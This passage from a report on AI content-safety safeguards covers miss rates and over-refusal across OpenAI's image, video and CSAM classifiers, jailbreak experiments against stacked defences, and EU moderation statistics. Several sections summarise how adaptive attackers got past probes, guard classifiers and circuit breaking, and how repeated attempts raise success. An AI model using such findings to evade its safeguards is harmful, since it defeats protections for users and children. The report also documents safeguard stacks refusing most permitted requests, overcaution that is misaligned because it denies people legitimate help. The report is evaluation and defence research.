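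There is no sign that the grader made this error, but a test of this kind would be better if people who didn't know the grader's verdicts also checked a sample of the images it passed. The results for thinking mode also need more caution because OpenAI ran the same prompts more than twice on average to collect enough violations. Several of the 464 images may come from one prompt, so they provide less evidence than 464 unrelated images would.

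### Different content, different layers

OpenAI's September 2026 results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 show that each layer's contribution varies with the kind of content. OpenAI tested two versions, Sunburst and Flare, and compared them with Images 2.0. For each test prompt, it recorded whether the user would get a safe image, an unsafe image, or no image because a safeguard had blocked the request. The table gives the results for Sunburst. The last column divides the unsafe images shown by the total shown and blocked.

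| Content requested | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Share of unsafe cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 3.7% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
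| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |
| Other, such as religious figures | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 6.4% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |

For sexual content, nearly all the protection came from blocking. If the filters failed, users could presumably get prohibited images from most of these prompts. For hateful content, most prompts produced a safe image, so there was much less for the filters to block.

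The results for wrongdoing prompts show why the overall success rate can mislead. Only about 13% of these prompts led to an unsafe case, but the safeguards missed more than a fifth of those cases. The percentages fit a set of 245 prompts, with 25 unsafe cases blocked and seven unsafe images shown. That is too few unsafe cases to estimate the miss rate precisely, but enough to distinguish it from the rate for sexual content, where the figures fit one miss in 173. A diagram that helps someone commit a crime may look like any other, so a classifier has to understand it to recognise the harm, whereas nudity is usually visible at a glance.

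The division between safe and blocked cases depends on the input filter as well as the generator. OpenAI counts a case as blocked if its safeguards stopped the prompt and no image appeared. The generator might have produced safe images for some of those prompts had it run. A stricter input filter could therefore lower the share of safe images without any change in the generator. It would also make the last column look better, because wrongly blocked prompts would count as caught violations.

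Some categories were small. The extremism percentages are consistent with a sample of only 39 prompts, so the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as about 7% even though the test found none. Across all prompts, Images 2.0 showed unsafe images in 1.64% of cases, Flare in 1.41% and Sunburst in 1.09%, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between either new version and the old one. Flare produced significantly more safe images than Images 2.0 and had fewer blocked cases. As with thinking mode, better behaviour by the generator didn't clearly reduce how often unsafe images reached the user.

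Comparisons between system cards are even riskier. The share of unsafe images shown for Images 2.0 was about 0.9% in its own card and 1.64% when OpenAI used it as the baseline for Images 2.5. The later test had different outcome categories and probably different prompts, so the rise doesn't mean Images 2.0 got worse.

Neither card includes an over-refusal rate. A system that blocked every request would score 100% on avoiding unsafe output, and these tests would not show that it also blocked permitted requests. In the 4o test, a modest gain in safety came with a large rise in over-refusal on the attackers' conversations. Without the same measurement for Images 2.0 and 2.5, readers cannot tell whether their safeguards distinguish prohibited requests from permitted ones better than the 2025 stack did or just block more.

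### Sora 2 and both kinds of error

For video, OpenAI did publish both error rates. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a test using thousands of prompts collected from people looking for weaknesses. OpenAI ran the prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the video model, which lacked the usual training to refuse. It then tested whether the production safeguards, which scan video frames, captions and transcripts of the sound, would block the results. Removing the model's refusals ensured that the test included plenty of violations.

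| Content | Unsafe videos missed | Permitted videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |

Self-harm had the lowest miss rate and the highest rate of wrongful blocking. Extremism had about ten times as many misses per violating video but a sixth as many wrongful blocks per permitted one. A stricter threshold for self-harm could explain this difference, but OpenAI doesn't give the thresholds.

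A difference in thresholds can't explain why sexual content with a real person's likeness had lower rates of both errors than sexual content without one. Either the classifiers were better at this task or the test videos were easier to judge. OpenAI uses additional classifiers for videos of real people, including some meant to catch non-consensual nudity, so better detection is plausible.

These figures don't cover consent, which OpenAI handled mainly through the design of the product. At launch, it blocked videos of real people except users who had opted in through a feature for sharing their likeness, and it let those users control how their likeness was used. OpenAI also acknowledges that some deceptive videos depend so much on context that classifiers can't easily detect them. A perfect score in the table wouldn't mean that the filters could catch those videos.

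Developers can also set different thresholds on the same classifier for different uses. OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to videos in Sora's public feed than to videos people made for themselves. This keeps more borderline material away from a large audience while still letting people make it.

### Stricter checks for images of children

OpenAI accepted many more false alarms when trying to protect children. At the launch of 4o image generation, it didn't let users edit realistic pictures of children. A classifier labeled each upload as showing no realistic person, a realistic adult or a realistic child, and OpenAI tuned it to choose "child" in doubtful cases.

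In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the children depicted realistically but only 77.6% of the adults. It may have mistaken some of the adults it missed for drawings, but OpenAI says it could label younger-looking adults in particular as children. An adult misidentified as a child could not use the editing tool on their own photograph.

When the classifier labelled an image "child", it was right 80% of the time. Children appeared in more than a quarter of the test images, but the share in real uploads may be quite different. The published figures imply that the classifier also applied the label to about 9% of the images without children. At those rates, if children appeared in 5% of uploads, just 35% of the images labelled "child" would show one.

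A wrong label here led only to a blocked edit. OpenAI required stronger proof before banning accounts for uploading known CSAM, acting on confirmed matches with identified material. McDowell writes that Runway permanently bans users who violate its prohibition on sexual content involving children, so a false accusation there is much more serious than a refused edit.

OpenAI's newer CSAM classifier also has to recognise drawings and animation. Newsroom America reports that SafetyKit, one of the companies that tried it before release, found that it detected 90% of such images that sexualised children. This figure measures recall, so it isn't comparable with the other early users' results described in the first section, which don't. Rodriguez and colleagues note that platforms have relied on only a few classifiers to find previously unidentified CSAM. Companies have had little basis for choosing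 between them because so few error rates have been published.

### From test prompts to live traffic

A miss rate of about 1% per hostile prompt can still let through many images. Users create 4 billion images each week with OpenAI's tools. If they made one attempt like those in the Images 2.5 test for every thousand images created, Sunburst's rate would mean about 44,000 unsafe images shown a week. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the true number is near that, because the test doesn't measure how often such attempts occur.

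Real users who want prohibited images may write less effective prompts at first, but they can change a prompt after a safeguard blocks it, and a fixed list of prompts doesn't measure that persistence. The developer may also have used similar prompts to improve the system. For Sora 2, OpenAI used its testers' findings to adjust prompt filters, lists of blocked terms and classifier thresholds, and it built the final test from prompts collected through the same kind of testing. If the prompts overlapped, the system would do better on the test than against unfamiliar attacks.

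Products also change faster than outsiders can check such results. OpenAI launched Images 2.6 in November 2026, about two months after the system card for Images 2.5, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for the new version. A buyer would need new measurements for each version, including the combined miss rate and over-refusal on the same traffic, because a change to the generator can alter how well unchanged filters work.

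## Experiments on whether layers fail together

In OpenAI's counts for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the input filter and output classifier appeared to miss almost unrelated sets of violations. Those counts came from a fixed list of prompts, so they don't show how layers fail against an attacker who adapts. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how seven text safeguards fail against such an attacker.

### Seven safeguards and three questions

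They protected two small open-weight language models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b, and tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests from a public test set called JailbreakBench. Most of their results are for Vicuna, which refuses less readily. They chose it because a system that rarely fails gives too few failures to compare. The seven layers were:

- a **likelihood filter**, which blocks prompts containing text that the model rates as improbable
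- a **token-anomaly filter**, which looks for unusual text without using a model
- a **guard classifier** with 8 billion parameters, which checks both the prompt and the answer
- **two probes**, one early in the protected model's network and one in the middle
- a **refusal-priming prompt**, a fixed instruction that makes the model readier to refuse
- a **perturbation aggregator**, which sends the model several slightly altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority, whether that is to answer or to refuse.

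An automated attacker knew which safeguard it faced and adjusted its prompts to it. A separate model graded the answers. The researchers ran each attack three times and asked three questions:

- Can the attacker get the same requests past each layer, using a different prompt for each?
- Do two layers miss the same prompt?
- How much gets through when the attacker faces the whole stack?

The joint-miss formula applies only to the second question. For a given request, two layers might each miss some prompt, yet each might catch the prompt that the other misses, so answering one question doesn't answer the others.

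### Two runs of the same attack

Layers can fail on the same requests without sharing a weakness, because some requests are easier than others to get Vicuna to answer. When the researchers attacked each layer separately, the correlation between two layers' failures (φ) ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard classifier. Repeated runs of the attack on the unprotected model agreed about as closely, with an average φ of 0.62 between pairs of runs.

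Five pairs of layers had a φ above 0.62, by at most 0.026. The control varied from 0.56 to 0.66, so an excess that small means little. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model lowered the average φ for the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts this pattern, since separately built layers can fail together just because some requests are harder to block than others.

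The experiment therefore provides no evidence that any particular pair of layers has a blind spot of its own. It doesn't show that the layers are independent either, because a φ of about 0.6 is well above 0, and a request that gets past one of these layers is much more likely than average to get past another. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% intervals typically about 0.34 wide, so a company couldn't use them to choose which layers to combine. The six pairs that included the guard classifier had a φ of 0.11 or less, but only because the guard missed so little that there was almost nothing to correlate.

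Grading errors don't seem to explain these results. One of the researchers labelled 618 answers without seeing the automated graders' verdicts and judged more of the answers harmful than the graders had. With those labels, none of the 15 pairs exceeded the control.

### Giving every layer the same prompts

The researchers next gave every layer the same 800 prompts, 100 from the attack on each layer and 100 from the attack on the unprotected model. The guard classifier blocked 786 prompts, the middle probe 30 and the token-anomaly filter 7. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none, so the φ between them was exactly 1. Running the prompts on the unprotected model as well showed that these two layers were inactive. Without that check, the φ of 1 could easily be mistaken for evidence of a shared blind spot.

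A high block rate can also be misleading. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but barely changed how many attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would otherwise have succeeded.

### What each layer added

The table shows how often two kinds of automated attack succeeded against Vicuna. The researchers used only the first kind against the assembled stacks. The last column shows how many of 100 permitted requests the system refused.

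| Safeguard | First attack succeeded | Second attack succeeded | Permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |
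| All except the guard classifier | 57% | – | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | – | 83% |

Five of the seven layers had no measurable effect on the first attack, the perturbation aggregator helped a little, and the guard classifier cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. A company with only these results would keep the guard classifier and probably drop most of the other layers.

The second attack would change that decision. It tried about a thirtieth as many prompts as the first and succeeded less often against every other layer, but it got past the guard classifier 19% of the time. It succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguard, so the guard seems to have added little. The refusal-priming prompt, which had been useless against the first attack, cut the second's success rate to 7%. Attacks on a protected model started from prompts already found by attacking the unprotected one, so these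 comparisons may understate how much each layer helped.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) also found that prompt-side safeguards can make little difference. It tested six and concluded that they mostly added noise around each model's tendency to comply or refuse. Nearly all the successful attacks were on two models, Granite-4.1 and Phi-4, whichever safeguard was used. On Granite, attacks succeeded 28% of the time with one safeguard and 62.5% with another, but no safeguard was best for both models.

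### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to predict how well a stack of layers would work from tests of each layer, by counting the requests on which separate attacks had beaten every layer. For the six layers other than the guard classifier, this predicted that 47% of attacks would succeed. When they attacked the assembled stack, 57% did. The strongest of the six layers alone had a rate of 65%, so the stack achieved less than half the predicted improvement. They also assembled four pairs of layers, and none did better than its stronger layer alone.

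The researchers attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between layers. For the pairs, where the gap was 7 to 9 percentage points, random variation between attack runs could explain most of it. Each run against the unprotected model succeeds on 74% of requests, but with a φ of 0.62, two runs both succeed on only about 67%. The same method would therefore predict a 7-point improvement from two layers that do nothing.

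Whatever the cause, the prediction was too optimistic in every comparison that had enough successful attacks to be informative. On Llama-2, the predicted attack success rate for the stack without the guard classifier was 1.3%, but the measured rate was 6.3%. Testing each layer separately therefore doesn't show how well the layers work together.

### Over-refusal in the assembled stack

Adding the other six layers to the guard classifier reduced the first attack's success rate from 3% to 2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also raised refusals of permitted requests from 26% to 83%. Some of those layers might help more against the second attack, but the increase in refusals is very large.

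The tests of individual layers didn't predict how many permitted requests the stack would refuse either. Tested separately, the layers refused 60 of the 100 permitted requests between them. If their refusals had been independent, the total would have been about 81, so they overlapped substantially. The assembled stack refused those 60 and another 23 that no layer had refused alone. The earlier formula for adding up false positives assumes that every layer evaluates the same request. Here the refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator both change what the model receives, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

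The stack refused 398 of a second set of 400 permitted requests. Both sets consist of requests that resemble prohibited ones. Unprotected Vicuna refused 8% of one set and 16% of the other. The stack's refusal rate on ordinary traffic would probably be much lower.

A stack can also combine its layers' scores without letting each layer block requests on its own. Anthropic's production system, for example, averages the scores of its probe and its classifier on the exchanges that the probe escalates. Cunningham and colleagues tested this kind of average on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. They set every version to the same refusal rate so that none could do better by refusing more. The probe's and classifier's rankings of the exchanges were less alike than those of two classifiers. Averaging the probe's and classifier's scores let through fewer attacks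 than using either alone or averaging the two classifiers' scores. The team chose the averaging weights using the same attacks it scored, which may exaggerate the gain.

### Do models from different companies fail independently?

Buying a second classifier from another company seems an obvious way to get different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the idea with nine language models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average φ between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges:

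equivalent votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

A panel of judges with this φ can't be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6, independent judges, no matter how many are added. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family or the style of prompt didn't remove the shared errors.

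Neither study tested content moderation, where the correlation could be higher or lower. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) came closer by testing checks on software agents' proposed actions. Two language-model judges together missed 5.2% of the actions that should have been blocked, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A layer of fixed rules and one judge together missed 1.3%, close to the expected 1.4%. Layers that work in different ways therefore look more promising than similar models from different companies, but a very different layer can still contribute nothing, as the token-anomaly filter in the Vicuna test shows.

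### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

Some tests of combined safeguards give more encouraging results. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, studied 15 safeguards and 19 existing attacks. They found that no single safeguard was best everywhere, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss in answer quality. They measured quality on ordinary instructions, which wouldn't reveal the over-refusal of borderline requests that Alotaibi and Ahmed found.

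Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested six filters, most of them on both prompts and answers, using 417 harmful requests. Nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter. However, one of the filters, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless prompt in a separate test, so a stack that included it would be unusable.

A more practical filter, LlamaGuard, flagged 6% of the harmless prompts. With Vicuna as the protected model, three of the attacks got past LlamaGuard's checks of both the prompt and the answer 8% to 10% of the time. If the two checks failed independently, their separate miss rates would give 4% to 5%. The rates include attempts that produced no harmful answer, so some joint misses weren't violations. The attacks generally weren't designed to get past filters.

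An attacker who takes the filters into account can do much better than the average result on a test set. Even if only 1% of violations get past both layers, someone who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The attacker may then be able to reuse whatever worked.

Luo and Han found that making more attempts can greatly increase the chance of getting a harmful answer, even when the request isn't disguised. Vicuna gave a harmful answer to 58% of plain harmful requests within five attempts and to 98% within 80. For Claude Sonnet 4, a much better protected model, the rate rose only from 5% to 9%.

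An attacker can also change the miss rates. On plain harmful requests, Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard classifier missed 2% and their middle probe missed 11%. If those misses were unrelated, the pair would miss only about 0.2%. After the attacker adapted to the probe, the probe missed all 300 attacks on Vicuna. Against prompts like those, the pair would catch only what the guard caught alone, even if their misses had looked unrelated on plain requests. Similarly, in the Deep Ignorance study, an attacker who combined two approaches got past both data filtering and circuit breaking.

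The low φ for Images 2.0 is therefore good evidence that the two filters caught different violations among OpenAI's prompts, but it can't show how well they would work against someone searching for prompts that both miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend treating any estimate of how much two layers' failures differ as an upper limit if it comes from tests with a weak attacker.

Even with a capable attacker, φ is hard to measure for a strong stack because its layers miss so few attacks. Against Llama-2 without any safeguards, the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests, and the three comparisons between runs gave values of φ from 0.17 to 0.50. The researchers conclude that their method works best where safeguards are weak. For a stronger system, it is more useful to measure how often determined people get past the whole stack. Anthropic's test of its production system found a single serious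 breach, which is evidence of the stack's strength but far too little data to calculate a correlation between its layers.

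## Error rates in platforms' published moderation records

Tests against determined attackers don't show how often a safeguard errs in ordinary use. The most detailed public figures on this come from social media platforms, because the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish them. These platforms mostly judge posts people have already uploaded, so only some of the lessons apply to companies whose models generate the content.

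### What platforms must publish

The DSA creates two kinds of public record. When a platform restricts a user's content, it must file a statement of reasons, which goes into a central database with the personal details removed. Platforms also publish summary reports, and those with at least 45 million EU users do so twice a year. The European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act* lists what these reports must contain, including how much content the platform removed, how accurate its automated systems are and how many accounts it closed. Platforms also report how many decisions users appealed and how those appeals ended.

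*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common, machine-readable template for the summaries. The largest platforms first had to use it for the second half of 2025.

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which predates the template, gives a sense of the division of labour between software and people. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million items in the EU, not counting advertisements and Marketplace listings, and 81% of those removals were automated. Nearly half of all the removals were spam, and without spam the automated share falls to 66%. It also varied a great deal with the kind of content:

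| Reason for removal | Items removed | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 377,837 | 77% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |

Facebook relied on software most for content that is easy to recognise without context. Its software also looks for copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules, so some automated removals repeat an earlier decision. The table doesn't show how many of the removals were right.

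Platforms also differ in what they label "automated". In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared eight platforms' summaries with the 630 million statements of reasons those platforms filed for the second half of 2025. TikTok labelled 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none of theirs as fully automated, although their summaries report extensive automation. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as manual but dated practically all of them to the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible.

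Even the number of decisions can differ between records. YouTube's summary lists about 30 million actions that it took on its own initiative to enforce its rules on users' content, while the database lists 170,000. TikTok's figures were 259 million and 169 million, respectively. Facebook's two totals were within about 7% of each other.

### Accuracy figures from eight platforms

The template asks for three measures of automated moderation: precision, recall and accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, whether the tool flagged the item or passed it. The three are enough to work out what share of the items in each platform's measurement broke the rules. With precision *p*, recall *r* and a violating share *b*, the tool misses *b*(1 − *r*) of all items and wrongly flags *br*(1 − *p*)/*p*. These two errors make up everything that accuracy leaves out, so:

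*b* = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*]

The table applies this to the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected. The ranges in the last column allow for rounding.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
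| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63–86% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 95–98% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |

If each platform calculated its three rates on a single set of items, the sets were very different. Almost everything in TikTok's set broke the rules, which can't be true of everything people post there. TikTok probably counted only items that a tool or person had already flagged, in which case its recall of 93.8% leaves out violations that were never flagged. Facebook's set seems to have consisted mostly of permitted content, as real traffic does, so its much lower recall of 52% may well come from a more demanding test.

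Facebook's accuracy of 100% is also compatible with missing nearly half of all violations. When no more than 1% of items break the rules, a tool that flags nothing is right at least 99% of the time. Taken literally, YouTube's figures for users' content are close to this case, with its tools catching about one violation in 670. That rate is hard to reconcile with the millions of actions in the same report. YouTube may have counted in an unusual way, but Trujillo and colleagues don't identify the reason.

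No single set of items could produce Snapchat's three figures. It may have averaged them over countries or over several tools.

Platforms also had to give these rates for each official EU language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. An overall average can hide a language in which a detector hardly works, as the earlier test with Zulu prompts showed.

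### Why reversals on appeal are a biased estimate

Appeals seem to measure error more directly. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures in the law's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them. That share covers only appealed decisions, so it can't be taken as the error rate for all moderation decisions.

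People who believe they followed the rules have more reason to appeal than people who know they didn't. Suppose that a share *w* of removals is wrong, that people appeal wrongful removals *k* times as often as correct ones, and that the platform decides every appeal correctly. Then:

reversal rate = *wk* / (*wk* + 1 − *w*)

The reversal rate alone doesn't show how many removals are wrong. If 10% of removals are wrong and wrongly treated users are four times as likely to appeal as other users, platforms reverse 31% of appealed decisions, about the rate the Commission reports. If both groups are equally likely to appeal, the same reversal rate means that 31% of removals are wrong.

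Trends in the reversal rate are also unreliable. Suppose the platform in this example halves its mistakes to 5% of removals, but also makes its appeal form so tedious that only the most aggrieved users complete it, which raises *k* to 9. Its reversal rate is then 32%, and an outsider would conclude that nothing had improved.

Dividing reversals by all decisions understates the error rate, because most people don't appeal. At the pace of late 2025, the eight platforms in the study by Trujillo and colleagues would file about 2.5 billion statements of reasons in two years. If that pace was typical, users appealed at most about one decision in fifteen, and probably fewer, since other platforms file statements too. The 50 million reversals are a rough minimum for the number of mistakes if the people who decide appeals are right, an assumption the next section examines.

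Cases that reach an outside body are an even more selective sample, since people who take a dispute that far are presumably quite sure they are right. In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed.

Appeals reveal even less about misses, because a person whose prohibited post stays up has no reason to complain. Other people sometimes do, and one of the out-of-court bodies accepts disputes about potentially violating content that a platform left up, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). But these complaints can reveal only the misses that someone noticed and objected to.

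How often a platform acts on a report also depends on who sent it. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received about 654,000 notices from users alleging illegal content and removed or restricted something in response to 19% of them. It acted on 79% of the 401 notices from trusted flaggers, which are organisations that national regulators recognise for their expertise. Those 401 notices exclude another 339 from trusted flaggers that Meta couldn't assign to either Facebook or Instagram, none of which led to a removal.

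### Meta's audits of its own removals

A platform can avoid the bias in appeals by having people review a random sample of its removals. Meta began publishing the results of such audits in 2025, after its mistakes had become a reason to change its policy.

In January 2025 Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes, and announced that it would rely less on automated enforcement. A few months later it reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about 50% between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* points out that Meta didn't explain how it calculated this, and reports that spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million over the same period. A platform that removes half as much will make about half as many wrongful removals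 even if its accuracy stays the same, so the 50% figure doesn't establish that Meta's removals became more accurate.

Precision is the share of content a platform acted on that really broke its rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company estimates it. Staff label samples of this content in several languages. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. The estimate covers most of Meta's enforcement actions.

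Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide results. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Instagram seems to have improved more than Facebook. The mistake rate is now slightly below the January 2025 estimate of 10% to 20%, but that estimate was too rough to show how much has changed.

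Meta also expressed the 2025 result as a share of everything people posted, of which it wrongly removed less than 0.1%. This is close to a false-positive rate because nearly all content is permitted. The 0.1% figure describes the risk to a typical post, while the one-in-ten figure describes the same mistakes in a way that is more useful to someone whose post has just been removed. With hundreds of billions of posts and comments in a quarter, a rate below 0.1% could still mean more than 100 million wrongful removals.

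These audits and the DSA figures measure different things. Facebook's precision was 96% in its EU summary for the second half of 2025, which covers automated tools. It was a little over 90% in Meta's worldwide audit for the third quarter, which also covers human decisions. The two figures also differ in region and probably in how Meta chose the items, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse people are than software.

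A quarterly average can hide a short failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what it calls a very brief period in late 2025. Meta doesn't say how long this lasted or how many posts it affected. The same could happen to a generator's filter, and a quarterly average might not show how badly it affected some users.

### Estimating misses from random views

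Precision does not measure violations that stay up. To track these, Meta has reviewers label a random sample of content views and estimates prevalence, the share of views that are of violating material. In the second quarter of 2026, prevalence on Facebook was 0.07% to 0.08% for nudity and sexual activity and 0.20% to 0.21% for violent and graphic content.

Prevalence measures how often people saw prohibited content, not the share of it that filters missed. A prohibited post with a million views therefore raises prevalence far more than one with ten. Prevalence also depends on how much prohibited material people upload. Meta attributes a rise in violent content on both platforms in the first half of 2026 to world events, so its filters may have caught the same share as before. Calculating recall would also require the number of violations that the filters stopped, measured in the same units.

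Estimating prevalence from a random sample of views is expensive because violations are rare. A simple random sample of about 3,500 removals is enough to measure a precision of around 90% to within one percentage point, but measuring a prevalence of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 380,000 views. A platform can reduce that number by sampling more heavily where violations are likely and then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling, but a small company may not be able to afford even the smaller sample. The cost may be one reason precision is easier to find in public reports than any measure of missed violations.

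The result also depends on the people who apply the labels. The prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, but Meta attributes this to better reviewer training and changes to how reviewers work. If so, the earlier estimates missed perhaps a third of the violating views in the sample.

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In its next report, Meta credited the large language models it had deployed to close gaps in enforcement with reducing nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Some of that drop could come from the change in measurement if the models that enforce the policy and the models that measure the result miss the same pictures. The same problem arose with OpenAI's automated grader for Images 2.0, and a blind check by people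 would help here too.

### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material

OpenAI's model card for the CSAM classifier it released in November 2026 covers both an offline evaluation on a fixed set of labelled images and an online evaluation on images that users had uploaded.

Recall has to be measured in the offline test, because nobody knows which unflagged images in live traffic are abusive. That test revealed the racial gap described in the first section, which a live audit of flagged images could not have found. The classifier was between two and a half and four times as likely to miss an abusive image tagged as showing a Black child as one tagged as showing a child from another group.

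Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the gap in protection for real children is this large only if the test images resemble the material in circulation. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on data from past cases held by NCMEC, and a classifier trained on another collection, such as the UK's Child Abuse Imagery Database, might have different weaknesses. They also consider American racial categories a poor measure of how people look. The researchers do not think these limitations excuse the gap, and they expect OpenAI to investigate the causes and show improvement.

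ROOST, which makes free safety tools and helped OpenAI distribute the classifier, highlights further limits from the card in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). The classifier performed worse on images of the youngest children, OpenAI hadn't tested it on video, and precision can be very different on real traffic than on a test set.

The last point is a severe case of the base-rate problem from the first section. Suppose, for illustration, that one upload in 100,000 is abusive and the classifier catches 90% of those. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about nine of every million permitted images. Measuring a rate that low with any confidence would require a test set of hundreds of thousands of permitted images.

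OpenAI's online evaluation partly avoids the problem by comparing the new classifier with its existing tool on user uploads, as Newsroom America reports. The first section's estimate of 48% fewer flags for about the same number of abusive images comes from this comparison. It doesn't require knowing the base rate, but it does limit the old tool's precision. If the new classifier caught the same abusive images with 52% as many flags, at most about 52% of the old tool's flags can have been correct. If the old tool's precision was 10%, the new classifier's is about 19%; if it was 40%, the new classifier's is about 77%. Those would mean very different workloads for the people who review the flags.

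Matching the old tool's count also doesn't show that the new classifier has high recall, because neither count includes abusive images that both tools missed.

The early users' results in earlier sections also have limits. The 72% confirmation rate from fal, which hosts generative models, covers only high-confidence flags, and other flags were presumably right less often. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, the share of flagged cases that led to a ban may understate precision, because staff can decide against a ban even when a flag is right. SafetyKit's figure for drawings and animations doesn't measure how many harmless drawings the classifier would flag.

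OpenAI gives the classifier free to organisations that apply and are approved. According to ROOST, they must have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. This condition makes sense because the classifier's precision depends so heavily on where it is used, and it means a person should look at a flag before anyone makes an accusation.

### What AI developers disclose about enforcement

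Companies that run generative models publish much less about live enforcement than the large platforms do. OpenAI describes its child safety process in words. It tries to detect and block prohibited requests, bans the accounts responsible and reports apparent CSAM to NCMEC. Its staff review a case only when a classifier has flagged possible abuse, so their decisions allow an estimate of the classifier's precision but not its recall.

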